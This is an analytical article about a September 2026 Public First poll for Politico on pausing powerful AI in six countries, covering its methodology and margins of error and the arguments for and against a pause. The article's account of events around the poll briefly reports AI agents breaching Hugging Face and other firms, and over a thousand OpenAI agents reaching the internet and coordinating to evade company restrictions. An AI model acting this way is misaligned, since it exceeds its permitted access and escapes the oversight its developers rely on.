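# The September 2026 Public First poll for Politico on pausing more powerful AI in six countries

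## The survey, its question and the events of September 2026

In mid-September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada and France whether development of more powerful artificial intelligence should pause or continue. In all six countries more people chose a pause. Молотов (2026) reports in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, an article for the Ukrainian news site Irta-fax, that support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%. About a fifth of respondents in the United States and France chose neither answer.

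### The pollster and its samples

Public First, a London company that polls for news organisations and businesses, conducted the survey for Politico, which covers politics and policy and has American and European editions. *New Polling for Politico on Tariffs* (Walkden, 2025), a note on Public First's website, describes the two organisations' joint poll of US adults on tariffs and trade in July 2025. British polls followed in February and August 2026.

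Public First had also polled on AI before. It surveyed 2,052 US adults in 2023 (Public First, 2023) and ran four more polls on AI in the US and the UK in 2024. According to *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026), Google then commissioned a survey of 5,583 UK adults in the spring of 2026. Google has an obvious interest in AI development continuing, but nothing in the reports suggests that its being a client affected the Politico questions.

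Politico published the American figures on 16 September, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a story from the Anadolu news agency, reported them the same day as 48% for a pause and 31% for continuing. Reports covering all six countries had appeared by 23 September. The American and six-country reports almost certainly describe one survey with six national samples, rather than a US poll followed by an international one. The pollster, the client, the dates (13 to 15 September) and the stated margin of error (2.2 percentage points) all match, and the American shares fall inside the six-country ranges. Both the US and the French results also include items on how likely advanced AI is to destroy humanity and on whether AI leaders who warn of this are sincere or merely marketing their products. Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français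 voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, a report for the French technology site Clubic, likewise treats the six countries as a single Public First survey for Politico.

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online in the US. It also surveyed 2,094 adults online in France, according to Levy (2026) in *IA avancée*, a report for the trade site Brief IA. The reports give only "more than 2,000" for each of the other four countries.

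None of these reports lists the characteristics that Public First used to weight the samples, or the languages of the questionnaire. The firm weighted its August 2026 poll of 2,007 UK adults for Politico by age and gender, region, and social grade (a British classification based on occupation), according to Walkden (2026) in *New Polling for POLITICO*. Walkden's February 2026 note on a poll of 2,042 UK adults lists the same characteristics. In its 2023 US poll on AI, the firm used age and gender, race, education and state. It probably used similar characteristics in Britain and the US in September 2026, but these earlier polls do not cover Germany, Spain, Canada or France. A national sample in Germany or Spain more or less requires a translated questionnaire, and Canada may have needed both English and French versions. The reports do not explain how Public First made the versions equivalent.

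Public First belongs to the British Polling Council, whose members agree to disclose how they conducted their published polls. The full question and the weighting details should therefore be on record, even though the press reports omit them.

### The question

Respondents chose between two opposed statements, each apparently with a reason attached. The press reports paraphrase the statements and do not reproduce them in full. In the Futurism article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) words the pause answer quite differently from the Anadolu story, and the Ukrainian and French reports give other versions. The last two rows below are translations.

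| Report | Answer for a pause | Answer for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | AI is "good enough"; pause development to reduce risks | Continue, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits |
| Landymore | AI is now advanced enough that development should pause outright | Keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits |
| Молотов | AI has already developed far enough, so further improvement needs a pause; this would reduce possible risks | Go on working on more powerful models, which should bring humanity significant benefits |
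| Levy | Suspend development of the most advanced models | Continue developing them in order to benefit from them |

None of these is the exact text. Two reports written in different languages include both the idea that AI is already good enough and the idea that a pause would reduce risk, so the pause statement most likely combined them. "Good enough" may well be Public First's own phrase, since the Anadolu story puts it in quotation marks. Landymore includes only the first idea, and Levy includes neither.

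What the pause would cover is less certain. Landymore writes of pausing "development", which could mean all work on AI. Молотов and Levy limit it to more powerful systems or the most advanced models. This narrower reading fits the other answer better, since every reported version of that answer concerns powerful or advanced AI. No report gives a length for the pause, a condition for ending it, or a body that would enforce it.

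Pollsters call this kind of question a forced choice. Respondents must pick between two opposed statements instead of rating each one separately or placing themselves on a scale. Public First had used the format on AI before. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), the firm's report on British opinion, describes making UK adults choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries such as China took the lead. Of those asked, 39% chose the frontier and 43% chose responsible development.

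The question was a forced choice, but in September 2026 about 21% of Americans and 18% of French respondents picked neither statement. The reports do not make clear whether they clicked "don't know", "neither" or something else. The reports also do not mention a middle answer, such as slowing development down or regulating it more strictly. Someone who held that view had to choose the nearer of the two statements or neither.

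### From answers to national percentages

People who complete an online survey never match the population exactly, because some groups answer more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, so that the sample matches known national proportions. If people under 35 make up 20% of a sample but 25% of the country's adults, each of them counts as 1.25 people and each older respondent as about 0.94. The published share for a pause is the total weight of the respondents who chose it, as a percentage of the whole sample's weight.

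To weight a sample by several characteristics, Public First usually uses iterative proportional fitting, or "raking". A program adjusts the weights until age and gender match the national figures, then adjusts them for region, and then for social grade or education. Adjusting for region slightly spoils the match on age and gender, so the program repeats these steps until everything matches at once. The firm "interlocks" age and gender, which means it sets a target for each combination, such as women aged 18 to 24, rather than only separate targets for women and for young people.

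Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster weights by. If people who take online surveys are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, gender and region, the weighted results will still overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology. This is a concern in a poll about AI, though Levy reports that 22% of the French sample never used AI.

The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that random sampling alone would produce, here at 95% confidence. If a pollster drew a great many random samples of the same size, about 95 in every 100 would give a figure within that distance of the true one. For a share *p* among *n* respondents the textbook formula is

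1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is largest when *p* is one half. For the 2,064 Americans it comes to 2.16 points, and that rounds to the published 2.2. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, has the same margin. Smaller groups have wider ones: for a subgroup of 500 people, say the voters of one party, the formula gives 4.4 points.

These margins of error are best read as minimums, because weighting some respondents more than others makes estimates less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the estimates, and the margin of error grows with its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults, had a design effect of 1.68, which raises the margin from 2.7 points for an unweighted sample of that size to about 3.5. Public First's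 published American margin of 2.2 points is what the formula gives for an unweighted sample, so it includes little or no allowance for weighting. The same design effect would raise it to 2.8.

Annenberg also used a probability-based panel, which people can join only if the organisers select them at random. Public First's notes on its other polls describe them only as anonymous online surveys. Commercial online polls mostly rely on volunteers who have signed up to answer questions. If this one did too, it lacked the random sample that the formula assumes. The 2.2 points would then be a conventional yardstick, useful for dismissing small differences but no guarantee of accuracy.

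The lead is the share choosing a pause minus the share choosing to continue. Its margin of error is wider than that of either share, because a sample with too many people on one side tends to have too few on the other. The American lead was 17 points, and its textbook margin of error of about 3.8 points, or nearly 5 with Annenberg's design effect, is too small to put the lead in doubt.

A pause was the most common answer in each of the six countries, but it is much less clear whether a majority wanted one. The highest national figure, 50.8%, is above half by less than the margin of error.

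### The weeks around the fieldwork

Public First conducted the poll just after several widely reported warnings about AI, some from inside the industry. Levy reports that at the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of large American laboratories called for international coordination and a slowdown in work on the most advanced systems.

AI agents operated by OpenAI then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had released its official report on the breach by 26 August, the date of the coverage cited in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). The attack therefore came at least two and a half weeks before the poll. The story was still developing when fieldwork closed. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's website ran a headline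 saying that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main hack. Hendrix groups the case with intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's agents, but the coverage he cites of Anthropic's disclosure dates from 9 October, too late for respondents to have seen it.

On 8 September, five days before fieldwork began, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, recount Coxon's warning that increasingly autonomous systems, and eventually models that improve themselves, could escape meaningful human control. They suggest that the resignation may prove a turning point in the politics of AI regulation. Landymore quotes Coxon's blunter public accusation that the company was "gambling with our lives" and his claim that the people building the technology sincerely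 believe it could kill everyone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with a long essay calling on the leading AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Newspapers covered it on 12 September, the day before Public First began interviewing people for the poll. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the call. The attack, the resignation and the essay therefore all came before the poll began.

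On 14 September, while the survey was running, the press reported that President Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. Some Americans in the sample will have answered before hearing this and some after, and the published results do not separate them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed slower development in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Levy does not date the speech, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the fieldwork.

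Activists from the campaign group PauseAI took their warnings to the European Parliament in Brussels on 21 September, and demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, two weeks after the survey closed.

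## Results in the six countries

The Express Tribune and Levy report the results for the United States and France. Молотов reports ranges across all six countries, and the results for the UK, Germany, Spain and Canada must fall within them.

| Country | Respondents | Pause | Continue | Undecided | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,064 | 48% | 31% | 21% | 17 |
| France | 2,094 | 48.3% | 33.4% | 18.3% | 14.9 |
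| UK, Germany, Spain and Canada (each) | more than 2,000 | 45.1–50.8% | 30.6–39.8% | 9.4–24.3% | 5.3–20.2 |

The undecided share is 100% minus the combined share for the two answers. The limits in the last row are calculated from the highest and lowest figures for each answer. The smallest possible lead is 45.1 − 39.8 = 5.3 points, which would occur only if the country with the least support for a pause also had the most support for continuing. The largest possible lead is 50.8 − 30.6 = 20.2 points. The undecided share must lie between 100 − 50.8 − 39.8 = 9.4% and 100 − 45.1 − 30.6 = 24.3%.

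Neither the US nor France had the highest or lowest share for a pause, or the highest share for continuing, so those three figures come from the UK, Germany, Spain or Canada. The lowest share for continuing, 30.6%, could be the American figure, since it rounds to 31%. In the country where 39.8% wanted to continue, the pause side led by at most 11 points, because support for a pause did not exceed 50.8% in any country. At most 15.1% of people there were undecided. That country was therefore more evenly divided than the US or France, and fewer people were undecided.

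Germany and Spain are reasonable guesses for that country, because Loupia reports that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than the others to see a serious risk of AI destroying humanity. But that was a separate question, and a country's answers to it do not determine its answers about a pause.

### Whether a majority wanted a pause

The highest national share favouring a pause was 50.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. This gives a range of 48.6% to 53.0%, so the result does not establish a majority. If exactly half of that country's adults favoured a pause, random samples of 2,000 people would show 50.8% or more about 24% of the time. Public First would have needed roughly 15,000 respondents for a 0.8-point lead over 50% to exceed the margin of error. The highest of the six estimates is also more likely than the others to be too high.

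In the country with the lowest share, 45.1%, people who would choose a pause were very probably a minority, because sampling error is unlikely to explain a 4.9-point gap from half. The shares in the US and France were about 2 points below half, which is within the margin of error, so a bare majority in either country is possible.

In all six countries, most respondents who picked one of the two statements chose a pause. The share was 61% among Americans (48 out of 79) and 59% in France, and the published ranges put it between 53% and 62% across the six countries. With the undecided included, it is not accurate to say that most respondents in every country wanted a pause.

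If undecided respondents had been made to choose, a pause would have reached 50% in the US and France with support from only about one in ten of them. In the least favourable case the ranges allow (45.1% for a pause and 39.8% for continuing), it would have needed about one in three. The undecided might well have split unevenly, but a pause would have missed a majority in either country only if they had very heavily favoured continuing.

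### The size of the leads

To work out the margin of error of a lead, score each respondent 1 for choosing a pause, −1 for choosing to continue and 0 for choosing neither. The average score is then the lead, *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the share for a pause and *p*₂ the share for continuing. Squaring the scores turns every −1 into 1, so the average squared score is *p*₁ + *p*₂. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing by the number of respondents, *n*, gives the variance of the lead:

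(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*.

The margin of error for a lead is 1.96 times the square root of the lead's variance. For the US, the variance is (0.48 + 0.31 − 0.17²)/2,064, or about 0.00037, which gives a margin of 3.8 points. The French margin is also 3.8 points, about a quarter of the French lead, so that lead is nearly as secure as the American one.

The smallest lead that the ranges allow is 5.3 points, which has a margin of error of 4.0 points with 2,000 respondents. A design effect of 1.5 raises the margin to 4.9, and one of 1.68, as in the survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, raises it to 5.2. The lead would still just exceed its margin, but a design effect above about 1.7 would put it in doubt. A lead this small occurs only if two of the extremes fall in the same country. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that a pause was ahead in all six countries,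 at least as far as sampling error is concerned.

### Differences between the countries

The highest and lowest national shares supporting a pause differ by 5.7 points. Because the two shares come from separate samples, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances. With 2,000 people in each sample, the margin of error for the gap is 3.1 points, or 3.8 with a design effect of 1.5. The gap exceeds both margins, so by that standard the two countries clearly differ.

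The standard is too easy to meet, though, because it assumes that someone picked the two countries before seeing the results. These two are the highest and lowest of six countries, which form 15 possible pairs. If half of adults in every country favoured a pause, random sampling would still put the highest and lowest results about 2.8 points apart on average. More than a third of the time, at least one of the 15 gaps would exceed the ordinary margin.

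A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 15 pairs of countries, the risk allowed for each pair falls to 0.33%, and the multiplier in the formula rises from 1.96 to about 2.94. The table shows the widest gaps in both answers with this correction, assuming 2,000 respondents per country.

| Comparison of the highest and lowest country | Gap (points) | Margin without design effect | With design effect of 1.5 | With design effect of 1.68 |
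|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, ordinary margin | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Pause, corrected for 15 pairs | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Continue, corrected for 15 pairs | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

The result on support for a pause is borderline. The gap between the highest and lowest countries exceeds the corrected margin if weighting did not reduce precision, roughly equals it with a design effect of 1.5, and falls short with the Annenberg figure. The Bonferroni correction is slightly too strict here because the 15 pairs of countries overlap. Tukey's range test, designed for comparing the highest and lowest values, gives margins of 4.5, 5.5 and 5.8 points, which hardly changes the result. The countries probably do differ a little in their support for a pause, but ranking them by it would be unwise.

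The countries differ more clearly in their support for continuing, where the gap of 9.2 points exceeds even the strictest margin in the table. This gap is much wider than the one for a pause, so differences in the share of undecided people must account for part of it. At least 18.6% were undecided in the country with the least support for continuing (100 − 30.6 − 50.8), compared with at most 15.1% in the country with the most. The pause figures alone therefore make the six publics look more similar than the full results do.

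The US and France had very similar results. Their shares for a pause differ by 0.3 points, and their shares for continuing differ by 2.4 points, which is within the 2.8-point margin of error for that comparison.

Differences in translation or in the national online panels could also produce a gap of a few points, which none of these margins covers.

### Voters, age groups and sexes

In the United States, support for a pause differed by 14 points between people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and those who voted for Donald Trump, more than twice the widest gap between any two of the six countries. Landymore reports that 58% of Harris voters chose a pause and 28% chose to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters.

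The press reports do not give the size of either group. The 2024 result suggests about 600 of each in a sample of this size, which would make the margin of error for the 14-point gap 5.6 points, or 6.9 with a design effect of 1.5. The party difference is therefore real. The 4-point lead among Trump voters is within its margin of error, which would be about 7.3 points, so they are best described as evenly split. For a lead that small to exceed its margin, Public First would have needed about 2,000 Trump voters, nearly as many people as the whole American sample.

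Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site, instead reports the 40% as the share of Trump voters who thought the US should not fall behind other countries even if that meant extra risks. That resembles a separate survey question about falling behind. Landymore's account is more convincing because it also gives the matching figure for Harris voters, although both questions could have produced the same percentage.

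Among Harris voters 14% were undecided, and among Trump voters 16%, compared with 21% of the whole sample. People who did not vote, voted for another candidate or did not say must therefore have been undecided more often. If the sample included 600 voters for each candidate, about 29% of the remaining respondents would have been undecided, with 44% for a pause and 27% for continuing. Support for a pause would then lead by about 17 points in this group, the same as nationally, despite the much larger undecided share.

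A U.S. survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026 found a similar party pattern on regulation. In that survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, whereas Trump voters in the Public First poll were split over a pause.

French voters also differed by party, though less sharply. Levy puts support for a pause at 55.8% among voters for the left-wing alliance Nouveau Front populaire, 50.6% for Emmanuel Macron's centrist alliance Ensemble, and 48.4% for the far-right Rassemblement national. The 7.4-point gap between the left and the far right would exceed its ordinary margin of error if each group had more than about 350 members, or more than about 520 with a design effect of 1.5. Groups of that size are plausible in a sample of 2,094, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive at best.

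All three French figures are above the national 48.3%, so the remaining respondents, who include non-voters and supporters of smaller parties, must have been less likely to choose a pause. Levy gives no party figures for continuing, so it is unclear whether these respondents favoured continuing more or were undecided more often, as the same group in the United States seems to have been.

Levy reports that 55.3% of people aged 18 to 24, apparently in the French sample, chose a pause, the highest share of any age group, even though only 4.8% of them never used AI. If this group had about 200 members, its margin of error was about 6.9 points, almost exactly the gap between its figure and the national one. The caution about picking extremes also applies, because this was the highest of several age groups. The result is good evidence that young French adults, most of whom use AI, were not unusually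 keen to continue, but weaker evidence that they favoured a pause more than older adults did.

Levy gives separate figures for men and women only on the question of falling behind. In France, 42.6% accepted that the country might fall behind in exchange for safer and more responsible AI, and 40.2% rejected falling behind. Half of French men (50.3%) rejected it, compared with 31% of women. With about 1,000 men and 1,000 women, this 19-point gap is far outside its margin of error of roughly 4 points. French women may well have been more willing than men to choose a pause too, but that is an inference from their answers about falling behind. In the UK and Canada, about 53% accepted falling behind for the sake of safety.

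## The case for pausing

Respondents who chose a pause did not have to give reasons. Most campaigners, researchers and politicians who want one make much the same argument. They say development should stop until someone can show that more capable systems are safe, because those systems may escape human control and a serious mistake could be permanent.

### The argument step by step

The fear of losing control rests partly on recent incidents. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to pause advanced AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders' office, lists several such incidents. Besides the intrusions by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, it describes an incident that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, in which more than 1,000 of its agents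 found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions.

These incidents are good evidence that developers do not fully control the agents they run now. The claim that people could lose control altogether is a forecast about later systems. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

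*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for safety rules strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would then have to show that a system is safe, as drug companies must, instead of critics having to show that it is dangerous. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) warns against relying entirely on tests of models. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a clean result does not prove that there is none. PauseAI also accepts that researchers may never learn to make such systems safe, in which case it thinks nobody should ever train them.

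Advocates of a pause think even a small risk of an AI system killing everyone or taking power for good is too much, because people could not learn from the accident and correct their mistakes, as they do with most technologies. William Lawrence, then the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, told voters that a 5% chance of disaster would be unacceptable. His examples were a bioweapon, authoritarians using AI to entrench their power, and a rogue AI hacker bringing down the economy. However, a country could eventually recover from an economic collapse, so the point about permanence applies to only some of the dangers advocates describe.

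Lawrence also argued that companies competing for market share would not slow down by themselves, and that only the federal government could make them. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if the technology outran their safeguards, but Sanders and Casar similarly argued that none had taken meaningful steps to honour this. The Next Web (2026) notes that the commitments depend on the companies' internal risk thresholds. A company can therefore keep its promise and continue development as long as it judges that it has not reached its own threshold.

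The argument for a pause assumes that researchers would use the time to learn more about safety. If they didn't, the pause would only postpone the danger. The argument also assumes that waiting would not do comparable harm, which opponents of a pause dispute.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since passed 31,000.

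The pause requested in the Future of Life Institute's open letter was narrower than many people assumed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that AI research in general could continue and people could keep using systems already on the market.

The companies did not pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute pointed instead to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained that no new laws had passed. The letter drew a great deal of attention to the issue, but it is not evidence of what a pause would achieve, because none took place.

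The institute's next big appeal appeared on 22 October 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*. It called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

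The 2025 statement covers less than the 2023 letter, since companies could keep improving their models short of superintelligence. But its prohibition is a conditional pause, which has no time limit and lasts until a stated condition is met. That could take decades. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes its purpose fairly, but the prohibition would work like a ban in practice because nobody knows how to meet the requirement.

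A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both appeals at length. When Sanders announced his September bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

### What would stop, and until when

| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Who would enforce it |
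|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI laboratories, or governments if they did not act |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
| PauseAI | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers can make it safe and keep it under democratic control | An international agency created by treaty |
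| Sanders and Casar's bill | Development of advanced AI, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | A new federal department has safety rules and a review process | That department |

PauseAI's 2024 proposal is the most detailed. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, or if its developers expected it to be more capable. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt. Inspectors would look for illegal training by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres. In a later version, PauseAI (2025) asks for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems and no longer names GPT-4 in its main demand.

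PauseAI admits that enforcement would become harder over time, because better chips and algorithms keep making training cheaper. It therefore suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of new training methods and limiting improvements in computer hardware. A long pause that at first affected only a few companies could grow into controls on much of computing.

The bill would pause advanced AI only until the new department was working and had set its rules. This condition is easier to meet than PauseAI's, but it fits the argument for pausing less well, because officials could write rules before anyone knew how to make very powerful systems safe. The bill would partly address this gap by requiring companies to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

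The permanent ban might also cover more than its name implies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower bar than outperforming all humans at most of them. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would extend to "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. Some existing models might qualify, depending on how officials interpret those terms. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two lawmakers for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, and called for a more measured approach.

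Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

Other researchers would start with a treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes an international body that would ban large training runs and restrict some research, though he concedes that checking compliance would be difficult. The Existential Risk Observatory wants a treaty under which a pause would begin only if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Someone who supports that treaty could still have told Public First that development should continue for now.

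### Sanders, Van Hollen and the poll

Sanders wants a pause on the most advanced AI, although his slogan, "slow it down", is milder than his bill. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to freeze the construction of data centres, and in August he wrote to the heads of three AI companies asking them to stop development. But he is not asking for a halt to all AI. Casar has said that the September bill would not pause every system, and that he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs.

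Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants mandatory safeguards and testing, which is less than a pause, although one of his remarks sounds like a call for a conditional pause when read by itself. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), a report on the Public First survey, quotes him as saying "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place" before he asks for those measures.

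His later proposals are closer to regulation. In a video message transcribed in 977 The Bay's *Van Hollen Calls on Senate to Act on AI*, he called for independent evaluation of AI companies and liability for the harm they cause. He also asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains AI until people can no longer intervene. His November plan would prohibit self-improvement that could let agents evade shutdown, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Companies could still develop more powerful models under these rules, though a strict ban on self-improvement might slow them considerably if they rely on AI to build new models.

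Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has gone further than Van Hollen. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 6 December she called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centres. She and Sanders both support Van Hollen's campaign to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority, although they want a full pause and he proposes less.

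Van Hollen did not mention the poll in his remark, and the 48% of Americans who chose a pause do not necessarily support his plan or Sanders's bill. Campaigners can also overstate what such figures show. After a survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 5% of Americans supported unregulated development, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence, a figure that must include everyone who was unsure.

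### How much the poll helps the case

Advocates of a pause can point out that it was the most common answer in all six countries, even though the other statement mentioned the benefits of advanced AI. In the United States, Harris voters preferred a pause by two to one. Trump voters were about evenly split, although Trump opposes a slowdown. Neither group clearly opposed a pause, which is unusual for a proposal to restrict a major industry.

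But the poll does not establish a majority for a pause in any country, and many people who accept the danger did not choose one. Landymore reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance of advanced AI destroying humanity, and the exact figure is probably the 63% in the Common Dreams headline. On that figure, since 48% chose a pause, at least 15% of Americans saw that risk but did not choose one, or nearly a quarter of those who saw it. Some who did choose a pause may have agreed only that AI is already good enough. The 2023 letter contains a similar idea, that society could enjoy an "AI summer" with the systems it already had, but a person can believe this without fearing a loss of control.

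Respondents also did not agree to any particular pause. Some may have imagined six months and others an indefinite halt, and Public First did not ask them about prison sentences, international inspections or limits on computer chips. They did have to weigh the benefits they might give up. When Public First raised another drawback, falling behind other countries, French respondents split almost evenly. A CBS News poll from the same month, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

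Advocates can reply that voters usually choose a direction and leave the details to lawmakers. They can add that support did not collapse when a pollster supplied some details. In a Data for Progress survey reported by Common Dreams, 68% of likely voters backed Sanders and Casar's proposal. This reasonably answers the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't show how many people would accept the downsides of enforcement.

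Supporters of a pause have a better reply, which is that AI companies need public consent to continue. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains that AI developers never asked humanity whether it wanted what they are building. On this view the companies need a majority for going ahead, and fewer than 40% of respondents in each of the six countries chose to continue. The argument is persuasive to anyone who thinks development should stop unless the public approves it, but people who think companies should be free to build unless the public objects can use the same figures to ask where the majority for a pause is.

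## The case for continuing

Between 30.6% and 39.8% of respondents chose the answer in favor of continuing, which was based on the benefits of advanced AI. Politicians who oppose a pause usually also argue that a country that stops may fall behind China, but no report of that answer includes this argument.

### What a pause would delay

A pause does harm by delaying the benefits of more powerful AI, even if nothing goes wrong while it lasts. Suppose more capable systems would help researchers find a treatment that saves 20,000 lives a year. If a one-year pause delays the treatment by a year, 20,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. Scientific discoveries and higher incomes would come later too. These losses grow with the length of the pause, so they could be very large for a conditional pause whose condition nobody yet knows how to meet.

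The argument is stronger if AI systems come to do much of the work of research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift in science from speeding up single steps of research to trying to replace entire workflows. If those attempts succeed, a pause on AI would slow discovery in many fields at once. But the report's co-chairs also say the field is growing faster than the systems around it can adapt. If hospitals and laboratories need years to absorb the tools they already have, a pause on newer ones would cause less delay than the simple calculation suggests.

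Everyday use is some evidence that people already benefit from AI, since they rarely keep using a product that does nothing for them. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, and that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily. However, most proposals for a pause would leave existing chatbots running. The benefits at stake are those that need more powerful general models, and these benefits are as much a forecast as the disasters that pause advocates fear.

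Those advocates can answer that a catastrophe would be permanent, while a pause only postpones the benefits. That is true for humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the pause would never receive those benefits. If a one-year pause cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 8 million lives on average, as many as 400 treatments like the one above would save in a year. But roughly 60 million people die each year, so AI that prevented one in eight of those deaths would save nearly as many. Someone who opposes a pause because of the benefits must therefore expect enormous gains or think that a pause would hardly change the risk.

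### The race with China

A pause binds only the countries that adopt it, so if American companies stop for a year and Chinese companies do not, China gains a year. House Speaker Mike Johnson called losing the American edge a national security threat, although he also wanted "some guardrails" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

The argument is partly about safety. If a less careful developer would build the same systems anyway, stopping leaves the danger in place and puts that developer in charge of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this case in November, when he said that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters story in AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese developers may have been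 less careful, or at least less open. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them.

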